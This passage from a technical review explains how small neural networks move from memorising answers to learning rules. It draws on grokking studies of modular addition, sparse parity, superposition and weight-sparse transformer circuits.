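### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, much as we add hours on a clock to find that three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle A = 360° × ka/113, and b and each possible answer c get angles B and C in the same way.

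1. It looks up the sine and cosine of A and of B, which it has learned for each number.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the total angle: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(A + B − C), which equals cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
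4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

A smaller sum makes this easier to follow. Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each number is worth 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°, so A is about 257.1° and B about 205.7°. The cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines −0.97 and −0.43. Step 2 gives a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which belong to the angle 102.9°, or two steps around the circle. The scores are:

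| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency raises the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 possible answers, a single frequency would always give two wrong answers a score of 0.998, so the network needs several. It used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Specifying five of the 56 frequencies takes about 22 bits, plus a description of the procedure, whereas listing the training answers takes about 26,000 bits.

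The weights could look periodic without the network relying on this method, so Nanda and colleagues also tested it by removing frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five made its predictions clearly worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The fit was less close inside the network, where a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons.

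### The rule forms before test accuracy jumps

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network had relied on them at each point in training. They calculated its loss with only those frequencies left in its outputs, and its loss on the training data with those frequencies removed. Removing them should ruin the network's answers if it uses the rule, but do little damage if it has memorised the answers, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies.

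In the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network fitted its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its training and test losses barely changed, but removing the frequencies hurt its performance more and more. The network was moving from stored answers to the rule, even on pairs it already got right. Its test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed most of the remaining stored answers, which had interfered with the rule on unseen pairs.

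So the sudden jump in accuracy comes from a gradual change inside the network. But these measurements can't predict the jump in a new network, because calculating them requires knowing which frequencies the finished network will use.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They found that the one with ordinary attention added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, and they named this method the clock algorithm. The other had fixed attention, so it lacked an easy way to multiply the two inputs together, which step 2 requires.

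The second network averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all add up to 13. The lines joining each pair are parallel, and their midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can read off the answer from the slice of the disc that contains the midpoint, which is why this method is called "pizza". The method requires only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

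The pizza algorithm fails on numbers that lie opposite each other. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Its scores equal the clock algorithm's scores multiplied by |cos((A − B)/2)|, which falls to zero for opposite points. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Which pairs come close depends on the frequency, so a network can compensate by combining several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, and the clock network got 100%.

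The algorithms can be told apart by how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs. On a scale where 1 means that distance is irrelevant, the value was 0.85 for the clock network and 0.17 for the pizza network. Other networks arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves and used neither algorithm.

Later work has tried to show that these are versions of one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as approximations to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisions. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed the flat disc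 expected from averaging two points, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation. They concluded that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

In contrast, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that networks trained on addition modulo 31 produced outputs that fit the clock formula, with distance scores between 0.976 and 0.990. Adding the pizza formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for outputs constructed to follow the pizza algorithm. The findings may be compatible, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined an early stage of the computation, while *Grokking Can Be Steered* examined its result. A network could start by averaging two points and later cancel the dependence on distance.

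Both algorithms replace the table with a few waves, so the dispute between storage and compression depends little on which description is right. But the disagreement shows how hard it is to tell which rule a network has learned, even for a task this simple.

### Why the rule replaces the stored answers

A network that already gets every training pair right seems to have no reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay supplies one. With weight decay, training minimises

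prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, the network can reduce its prediction error by giving the right answers higher scores, which makes it more confident. But higher scores require larger weights, and the penalty grows with those. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If a network contains a memorising circuit and a more efficient rule circuit, training lowers the total by strengthening the rule and weakening the memory. There is a delay if the network also learns the rule circuit more slowly.

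Efficiency depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs more weight for nearly every new example, while a rule circuit already gives the right answer and can stay as it is. Suppose, in made-up units, that each memorised answer adds 1 to the sum of squared weights and the rule takes 1,400 in total. Memorising then requires a smaller sum than the rule for 1,000 examples, but a larger one for 3,000. The sums are equal at 1,400 examples, and Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

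They checked this on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same scores as the dataset grew. In networks that had learned the rule, weight size did not depend on the amount of data. They put the critical size somewhat below 1,500 pairs. This is far more than a count of bits would suggest, since a 400-bit program for modular addition is shorter than a list of 60 answers. A network can evidently need large weights to carry out a short rule, so efficiency in this sense is related to description length but isn't the same thing.

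The theory also predicted that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, because memorising then needs smaller weights than the rule does. Nobody had reported this effect when Varma and colleagues tested for it. They trained networks on the full table until the networks were always right, then continued on part of it. When that part was smaller than a threshold, accuracy on the other pairs fell from near perfect to near zero, which they called ungrokking. The threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the theory requires, because that strength doesn't affect which circuit needs smaller weights. Ordinary forgetting is a poor explanation, because the second stage removed examples without adding new or contradictory ones.

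Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. They ran 200 networks on datasets of between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six showed it clearly at the end of training. One levelled off at 83% accuracy on the test pairs. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from ungrokking, because the theory allowed mixtures but did not require them, and some of the runs might have generalised fully with more training.

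### Grokking without weight decay

The main difficulty for this theory is that grokking also happens without weight decay. The division network that took nearly a million steps was trained without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports that the weights of addition and subtraction networks kept growing throughout training, even as the networks generalised. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites similar results from two other groups, one of them on handwritten digits. But Nanda and colleagues found that their networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (a restriction meant to prevent overfitting).

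Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent favours efficient circuits. Kaarel and Dmitry offer a possible reason in their published discussion, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*. They argue that a network that starts with small weights will tend to reach solutions with small weights first, because these take fewer steps. That would keep efficiency in the explanation, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since growing weights would no longer be evidence against it.

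Two papers defend the role of weight size with more specific claims. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as purely observational and argues that weight size causes the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a delay only if the memorising solution has much larger weights than the rule. All 20 of its networks trained on modular multiplication showed the delay. In 15 runs on parity, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden inputs contain an odd or even number of −1s, the weights ended up larger than when the network first fitted its training data. Those networks had generalised by the time they fitted it.

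### Complexity that rises and then falls

If a network moves from a stored table to a rule, it should become easier to compress. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, tested this on modular arithmetic. Compressing the raw weights as an ordinary computer file gives a poor estimate, because most of their digits are noise left over from the random starting point and the training procedure. So they first replaced the weights θ with a simpler set θ′, allowing the loss to change by no more than a tolerance ε. The complexity is then

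min { K(θ′) : |loss(θ) − loss(θ′)| < ε },

where K is Kolmogorov complexity. They used the size of the compressed file as an upper limit on K. Their method produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than simpler approaches did.

In the networks that generalised, complexity rose while they fitted the training data, peaked around when they had memorised it, and fell as accuracy on unseen pairs improved. Changing the tolerance changed the complexity values but not this pattern. Networks trained without regularisation also became more complex as they memorised, but they stayed complex and never generalised.

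This is the most direct evidence so far for the compression account of grokking, but the training method contributed to the result. DeMoss and colleagues added noise to the weights, which wipes out fine detail, and penalised weight matrices that used many independent directions. Both push a network towards weights that compress well, so complexity might have fallen somewhat even if there had been no rule to learn. But the training method doesn't explain why complexity rose first, or why it fell just as the networks began to generalise.

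### Networks that generalise without a delay

Not every network memorises first and compresses later. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) had to restrict training to 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 to produce the memorising phase, because its networks generalised without the usual delay when trained on more of the table. Dmitry reports that in most of the designs he tested with Nina Rimsky, accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply long before training accuracy passed 50%.

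Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a network with room to memorise its training answers doesn't always memorise first. They trained transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes p. To estimate how much each could store, they trained the same kind of network on random labels, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. For p = 113, the training answers take about 43,000 bits if they are treated as random, so a network with roughly 55,000 weights should have room for all of them. But networks well above that size generalised with no delay.

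Song and Ye explain this as a race between two processes, which they timed separately:

- The memorisation time is the number of epochs a network needs to fit 99% of a random-label dataset with as many bits as the division training set.
- The generalisation time is the number of epochs it needs to get 99% of unseen divisions right when trained on the real table.

Larger networks were faster at both, but memorisation sped up more steeply. From ten primes between 97 and 139, they fitted the formulas

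memorisation time ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f) and generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11),

where P is the number of weights and f is the share of the network's capacity that the training answers would fill. For p = 113, the formulas give roughly these times:

| Weights | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 2,800 | 210 |
| 250,000 | 90 | 97 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |
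| 10,000,000 | 3 | 2 |

A network with 125,000 weights has more than twice the capacity it needs to store the answers, but storing them would take over ten times as long as learning the rule. Memorising becomes the faster process at around 250,000 weights, so a delay between memorising and learning the rule should begin to appear at roughly that size.

The measured crossing points put the ten primes in almost the same order as the network sizes at which all ten training runs showed a delay (rank correlation 0.988), but they were typically about 48% higher than those sizes. This offset changed with the training settings, so the method must be recalibrated for each set-up. Another weakness, which Song and Ye acknowledge, is that a network may be memorising while it learns to generalise, so the generalisation time doesn't measure one process in isolation.

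In the table, generalisation becomes the faster process again for very large networks, which leaves a middle range of sizes where networks memorise first. The range narrows as p grows, because the training set gets larger. According to the formulas, it disappears at p ≈ 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), where the two times would be equal only for a network with about 1.8 million weights, at about nine epochs. Above this critical prime, no network should consistently show a delay, whatever its size. When Song and Ye tested larger primes, they found five exceptions, at 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The predicted trend is right, but 168 is only approximate.

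So the order of events depends on which process is faster for a given network and dataset. Compression can begin before the network has memorised all the answers.

### A delay with nothing memorised

A similar delay can occur in networks that cannot memorise, so the delay does not prove that a network memorised first, although it is sometimes taken as a sign of this. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) report producing such a delay in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. Their networks had 170 weights and were linear, so the output was always a weighted sum of the inputs. The data contained two patterns plus random noise, and these networks could learn the patterns but couldn't fit the noise in each example.

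In one experiment, strong weight decay forced a network to learn only one pattern, and training then continued with weaker decay. To learn the second pattern, the network had to pass through weight settings with a higher total loss, so gradient descent kept it where it was. The randomness of training on small batches eventually moved it past them. This took about 5,500 epochs, compared with about 10 for a network that started from random weights. The waiting time grew exponentially as the learning rate (the size of each training step) was reduced, much as a chemical reaction slows at lower temperatures.

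Another run used only 25 training examples. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then dropped sharply until it nearly matched training error. The curves resemble those for modular division, except that training error never came close to zero.

Ersoy and Wiesner's experiment means that a late drop in test error is not enough to show that a network memorised anything. It doesn't show that networks trained on arithmetic get stuck in the same way, because Ersoy and Wiesner deliberately started their networks in the trapped state. It also doesn't cast doubt on the memorising phase found by Nanda and colleagues, whose evidence came from removing frequencies rather than from the shape of a curve.

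### Between a table and a rule

A network may do more than store answers during a memorising phase. Merrill and colleagues, whose main experiment was on parity, also trained a network on addition. Before it learned the full rule, it correctly answered an unseen pair if its training data included the same two numbers in the other order.

At that stage, the network behaves like a table with one entry for each pair of numbers, regardless of order. This is compression, since it exploits a real regularity to store fewer answers, and it lets the network correctly answer a pair it was trained on only in reverse order. But the table still grows with the square of the modulus, and the network has no answer for a pair it wasn't trained on in either order.

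The network may not have had to learn this regularity from the data. Power and colleagues found that tables in which order doesn't matter usually take less data to learn. They suggested that this is partly due to the design of transformers, which can treat a + b and b + a alike by ignoring the positions of the numbers. Some of the networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* always treat them alike, because they add the two inputs together before doing anything else. Such a network would answer swapped pairs correctly even if it had learned only a list of answers from the data.

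## The parity task: when the sparse solution generalises and the dense one does not

The idea that networks keep rules in sparse structures and memorised data in dense ones comes largely from an experiment by Merrill and colleagues on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a row of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and only three positions matter. The answer is the product of the numbers in those positions, which is 1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 if an odd number are. If they hold −1, 1 and −1, the answer is 1, whatever the other 37 numbers are. The network has to learn from examples which positions matter. Finding only one or two of them doesn't help, because any position it misses can flip the answer.

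The rule takes about 21 bits to describe. There are 9,880 ways to choose three positions out of 40, so identifying the ones that matter takes about 13 bits, and listing the answer for each of the eight combinations of values they can hold takes 8 more. The training set had 1,000 examples out of about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Storing its answers takes 1,000 bits, plus whatever it takes to recognise each example.

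Merrill and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and trained it with weight decay. They ran the experiment five times, with new training examples and new random weights each time. The networks grokked, and their accuracy on 100 test inputs jumped from about 50% to 100%.

### The active subnetwork

Merrill and colleagues measured how many neurons a network relied on by removing hidden neurons, smallest incoming weights first, and stopping just before any prediction changed. They called the remaining neurons the active subnetwork. It shrank by orders of magnitude as test accuracy jumped, and ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons in the five runs. Calculating its size requires only the training data, whereas the frequency measurements of Nanda and colleagues require knowledge of the finished network.

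Merrill and colleagues also traced the final neurons back through training. Until shortly before the jump, their incoming weights were about as large as those of a random group of neurons. Those weights then grew rapidly, while most other neurons' weights shrank towards zero. The final neurons alone reproduced the whole network's predictions only from the jump onwards, and the remaining neurons then matched those predictions less well than before. Merrill and colleagues describe this as competition between two largely separate subnetworks, a dense one that dominates first and a sparse one that takes over. They saw the same pattern with a tenth of the weight decay and with four relevant positions.

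The count of active neurons is strict, since a single changed prediction is enough to stop the pruning. A network with many borderline answers will therefore look dense even if a few neurons produce most of its output. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) examines the weights directly in a similar task. The network was trained on 1,200 sequences of thirty ones and zeros in which only the first three digits mattered. While it was memorising, it had large weights from all thirty digits. As it generalised, the weights from the 27 irrelevant digits fell close to zero. Most weights changed smoothly, but test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the last connections to those digits.

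The number of neurons left at the end depends partly on the kind of weight decay. Pearce and colleagues penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values (L1), because the more common penalty on the sum of squares (L2) left redundant neurons. For example, a neuron with one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1, can be replaced by two copies with all four weights at about 0.71 without changing the output. The sum of squares is 2 either way, but the sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83, so only L1 favours the single neuron. Merrill and colleagues used an L2 penalty and still ended with very few neurons, so L1 isn't essential.

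Two later studies also link fewer active neurons to generalisation. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), networks learned parity much earlier than an ordinary dense network when they had mechanisms that regulate how often neurons fire and change how neurons connect. Networks with the best settings ended with about seven active neurons on average. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports that many neurons became inactive when a network grokked a classification task based on a simple model of a magnet. How sparse the network became depended on weight decay and the initial size of the weights.

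### Eight, six and four neurons

Parity over three positions has eight combinations of values, and the simplest network has one neuron for each. The neuron for (1, 1, −1) has input weights 1, 1 and −1 and adds a constant of −2. If the input matches, the neuron's total is 3 − 2 = 1. If any value differs, the total is at most 1 − 2 = −1, and the ReLU turns it into zero. The neuron's output weight is the right answer for that combination.

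The eight-neuron network is a lookup table with eight rows. A table of the whole training set works the same way. Each neuron uses all 40 numbers of one example as its weights and adds a constant of −39, so it responds only to that example. The eight-neuron network generalises only because it ignores 37 of the 40 numbers. Each of its rows matches about 137 billion possible inputs, including about 125 of the 1,000 training examples.

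Merrill and colleagues found a way to do the same job with six neurons. Two of the neurons each respond to three combinations and push the answer towards −1. This push is wrong for one combination in each group of three, so each group has another neuron that outweighs it for that combination. The last two neurons handle one combination each.

Four neurons are also enough, as a reviewer of their paper pointed out. The answer depends only on the sum S of the three numbers, which can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. One neuron always outputs 1, and the output is

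1 + 2 × ReLU(S − 1) − ReLU(S + 1) − ReLU(−S − 1),

which gives −1, 1, −1 and 1 for the four sums, as it should. This network uses a regularity that the eight-row table leaves out: it doesn't matter which of the three numbers are −1, only how many are. With ten relevant positions, the table would need 1,024 neurons and a network that uses the sum only 11.

Training with weight decay found sparse solutions, but none of the five runs reached the smallest one, which has four neurons. A sparse network therefore isn't necessarily the smallest one that can carry out a rule. Merrill and colleagues inferred from the sizes alone, without decoding the trained weights, that the networks used something like the six- and eight-neuron designs. The sizes give some support to this inference, since no run ended with seven or nine neurons.

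### The opposite claim

A reader argued almost the reverse in a comment on *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, by Nanda and Lieberum (2022), an early account of the work on modular addition. The reader reasoned that if only one neuron in a layer responds to each input, the layer is a table of inputs and outputs, and it can only memorise. Compressing the data requires several neurons to respond at once, so that each can handle a pattern that several examples share. An algorithm, the most compressed solution, would then probably be denser than a table.

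The parity designs make it possible to compare the two claims in numbers.

| Network | Neurons | Input weights | Neurons active on an average training input | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of all 1,000 training examples | 1,000 | 40,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Eight-neuron rule | 8 | 24 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Six-neuron rule | 6 | 18 | 1.25 | 21% |
| Four-neuron rule | 4 | 9 | 1.75 | 44% |

Networks further down the table use fewer weights but have a larger share of their neurons active at once, so the rule has sparser weights and denser activity than the stored examples. Merrill and colleagues counted the neurons a network needs for all its answers, while the comment was about the neurons active on one input, so they can both be right.

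The comment's claim that a layer with one active neuron can only memorise is too strong. The eight-neuron network has one active neuron on every input, and it is right on all 1.1 trillion of them. Such a layer memorises only if each neuron's response depends on the whole input. A neuron that depends on only three numbers responds to a category, made up of all the inputs that share the same values for those three.

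The percentages also depend on which neurons we count. The trained network still has all 1,000, and if we include the idle ones, the eight-neuron rule has one active neuron in 1,000, the same as the table of examples. So sparse activity alone can't show whether a network has learned the rule or the table.

### Memorised examples can overlap

A network can memorise examples without using a separate neuron for each one. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) points out that using one neuron per example would be very inefficient, and that stored examples are ideal for superposition. Superposition means representing more things than there are neurons, by giving each thing its own pattern of activity across shared neurons. These patterns interfere when several occur together, but each input to the network is a single training example.

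They tested this with a network that compresses 10,000 numbers into two and then tries to rebuild the original. For an input x, it computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where h is the pair of hidden numbers, x′ is the reconstruction, and the same weights W do both jobs. Each of the 10,000 numbers stands for one feature of the input and is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input has about ten features. The two hidden numbers place each input at a point on a plane.

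With few training examples, the points representing them formed a regular polygon, one corner per example, while the positions of the individual features looked disordered. With thousands of examples, the network represented general features instead of storing individual examples. Five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the rest. For datasets in between, neither pattern was clear and average test error rose, so the network showed double descent as the amount of data increased.

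Henighan and colleagues measured the switch by calculating how much of the hidden space each example or feature has to itself:

D = |h|² / Σⱼ (ĥ · hⱼ)²,

where ĥ is h scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all examples (or all features). For five equally long arrows spaced evenly around a circle, the sum comes to 2.5 times the squared length, so each has 0.4 of a dimension. In general, T examples sharing two dimensions get 2/T each. As the dataset grew, this number became small for every example and large for five features.

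Adam Jermyn, who replicated the experiment for Henighan and colleagues, tested two explanations for the training set size at which the switch happens. If the network switched because weight decay limited how many examples it could store, stronger decay should make it switch with fewer examples, but it made no difference. The switch instead came when each feature had appeared in roughly ten examples, however rare the features were. The timing was less regular in networks with more hidden numbers.

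Jermyn also repeated some examples in the training data. Storing a feature that appears in 0.1% of T examples improves the reconstruction of 0.001T inputs. Storing one example that appears R times improves the reconstruction of about ten features (0.001 × 10,000) R times. By this rough estimate, storing the example helps more than storing the feature when R is greater than T/10,000. With 30,000 examples, that means more than three repeats, and an example that appeared five times in such a dataset replaced one of the five general features. The full results were noisier than the estimate, especially for smaller datasets. A network can therefore store general features and a few memorised examples in the same two numbers.

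Five memorised examples form a pentagon, and so do five general features, which weakens any test based on the form of a network's internal structure. In both cases, the two hidden numbers are active on most of the inputs they represent. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out whether the corners represent examples or features.

### Lottery tickets

If sparse structure caused generalisation, giving a network the right number of weights from the start should remove the delay in grokking. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested this using the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that could learn the task well on their own. To get such a subnetwork, or ticket, they did the following:

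1. Train the full network until it generalises.
2. Remove the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train again.

With tickets, accuracy on unseen pairs in addition modulo 67 rose almost together with training accuracy. Tickets also shortened the delay between the two on parity and several other tasks. Tickets taken from a network that had not yet generalised didn't fully generalise.

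Minegishi and colleagues then tested whether the ticket generalised sooner just because its starting weights were smaller in total, or just because it had fewer of them. They scaled down the starting weights of a full network until their total size matched the ticket's, but this network still generalised much later. They also used four other methods, one of them random, to choose which weights to remove before training, leaving the same number as in the ticket. These networks did no better than the full one, so which connections were kept mattered more than how few there were.

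*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* gives a reason to doubt the first of these checks. Its networks learned addition modulo 59, and it compared changing the size of the weights once with holding it fixed throughout the rest of training. A single change had little effect, because the weights soon drifted back. Holding the size fixed had a large one:

| Total weight size, relative to its usual value at generalisation | Median steps to generalise |
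|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

Minegishi and colleagues showed that small starting weights aren't enough to remove the delay, but that the right ticket is enough. They matched the weights only at the start, so weight size could still matter later in training. The effect of holding weights large carried over only partly to the parity task.

In another experiment, they took a network that had memorised its training pairs and, without changing its weights, trained a mask that selected which ones to keep. Average accuracy on unseen pairs was 80% after 1,000 epochs and 92% after 2,000. Ordinary training with weight decay was faster, reaching 95% after 1,000 epochs.

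Minegishi and colleagues conclude that generalising depends on finding a good structure. But a mask can also contain the solution. Their network had roughly 100,000 weights, so the mask can hold nearly 100,000 bits, far more than a rule for modular addition needs. Training the mask on the examples may have built a rule out of the available weights instead of uncovering one already there. Similarly, a ticket from a network that has generalised retains some of what that network learned.

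### Language models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to understand. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The training also limited activity, but only to about one unit in four. With sparser weights, more units could be active at once without each one representing several unrelated things. This partly resembles the parity rule, which has few weights and relatively high activity, but in the running total that passes between layers, sparser weights made activity sparser too.

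To find the circuit for a task, the researchers trained a mask to keep as few units as possible while the network still chose correctly between two continuations. They replaced the activity of each unit outside the mask with that unit's average. Circuits found this way across 20 small tasks showed the 16-fold difference in size mentioned earlier. Removing only the circuit from the full network badly damaged its performance on the task.

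One circuit determines whether a piece of quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is about to end, an attention layer finds the place where the first neuron responded and copies the second neuron's value from there.

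Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, two give 0.2, and the threshold lies between them. A nested list of 40 tokens with two opening brackets gives only 0.05, so the circuit outputs one bracket. From this, the researchers predicted that the full model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also caused errors by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. Making the list longer caused errors in dense models of similar ability too.

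These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense models, and most of their weights remain unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the text on which removal made a difference, and tested the description on new text. A description passed if restoring the weight only where the description applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. Short descriptions passed reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

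Pruning a network after training may not have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image models and found that their circuits didn't become simpler. The paper suggests that training can organise a computation around sparse weights, whereas later pruning leaves the old organisation in place. Ordinary language models may have fairly sparse circuits even without sparse weights. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that they could describe such models' computations as sparsely with neurons as with the learned features that researchers usually use instead.

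### Circuits that pruning creates

A small circuit that does a task well may differ from what the full network does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks and a weaker, less consistent advantage on the third. Drori then made up a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about ten units.

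In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the answer is "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by using the first name, or by using the second and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method alone. Out of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the accuracy target, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second method.

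Drori blames the pruning procedure and leaves open whether sparse training itself is useful. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found a related problem in models trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) in a dense model overlapped a great deal with the ten in a sparse one. But many heads had equal scores, and the program chose among them by their order in its list. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, most of the overlap disappeared.

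### Readable networks and networks that understand

Sparse circuits can help people understand a network. For example, people who had read the bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes that the full model would make. But the same circuit is evidence against the claim that the network itself understands its task. The circuit tracks how common opening brackets are in the text, which matches the depth of a list only when the text is short. On Freeborn's definition, the model has picked up a real regularity but not the one that determines the answer.

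A network can be fully readable without containing a rule. In the network that stores 1,000 parity examples as a table, each neuron's weights encode one training input and its output weight gives the answer. A person could describe every neuron in a single sentence and predict what the network does on every possible input, but the network gives no answer for nearly all of them. The modular addition networks answer every sum correctly, but they are harder to read because their rule is spread over most of their neurons.

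## Networks that learn a rule and its exceptions together

A network can learn modular addition from data in which most of the answers are wrong, while also memorising the wrong answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on half of the table for addition modulo 113, about 6,400 pairs, after replacing up to 80% of the answers with random wrong ones. At 80%, about 1,300 pairs keep their right answer. But the wrong answers are spread over 112 values, so a pair is still 28 times as likely to have its right answer as any particular wrong one.

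Networks with enough neurons fitted every training answer, right or wrong. The larger of these networks generally did at least as well on unseen pairs as the smaller ones. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, their test accuracy was poor. Liu and Lu found that the networks had still learned the rule, but that the stored wrong answers interfered with its output.

### Separating the rule from the wrong answers

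Each hidden neuron in these networks has three lists of 113 weights, one for the possible first numbers, one for the second numbers and one for the answers. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies, like those in the Fourier algorithm. Liu and Lu split every neuron as follows:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the neuron's answer weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in all three lists.
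3. Put everything else, the residual, into a separate copy of the network.

The network made of dominant frequencies got nearly all unseen pairs right, even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. The residual network kept most of the ability to reproduce the wrong answers but did poorly on unseen pairs.

The filter probably didn't supply the rule itself. A wave has a frequency and a phase, which is where in its cycle it starts. The waves add numbers correctly only if the phases for the two inputs add up to the phase for the answer. The phases in the filtered neurons roughly met this condition, and training must have set them, because the filter doesn't adjust phases or check answers. Liu and Lu also replaced the ReLU in trained networks with a function that squares its input. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while the networks reproduced fewer of the wrong answers.

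The method also had some effect on a transformer, where keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output weights raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. Accuracy on training examples with wrong answers fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on those with right answers fell only to 98.1%. But frequency filtering works only if someone already knows that the rule consists of waves. It also doesn't divide the network into two parts that add up to the original, because ReLU acts on the sum of a neuron's inputs.

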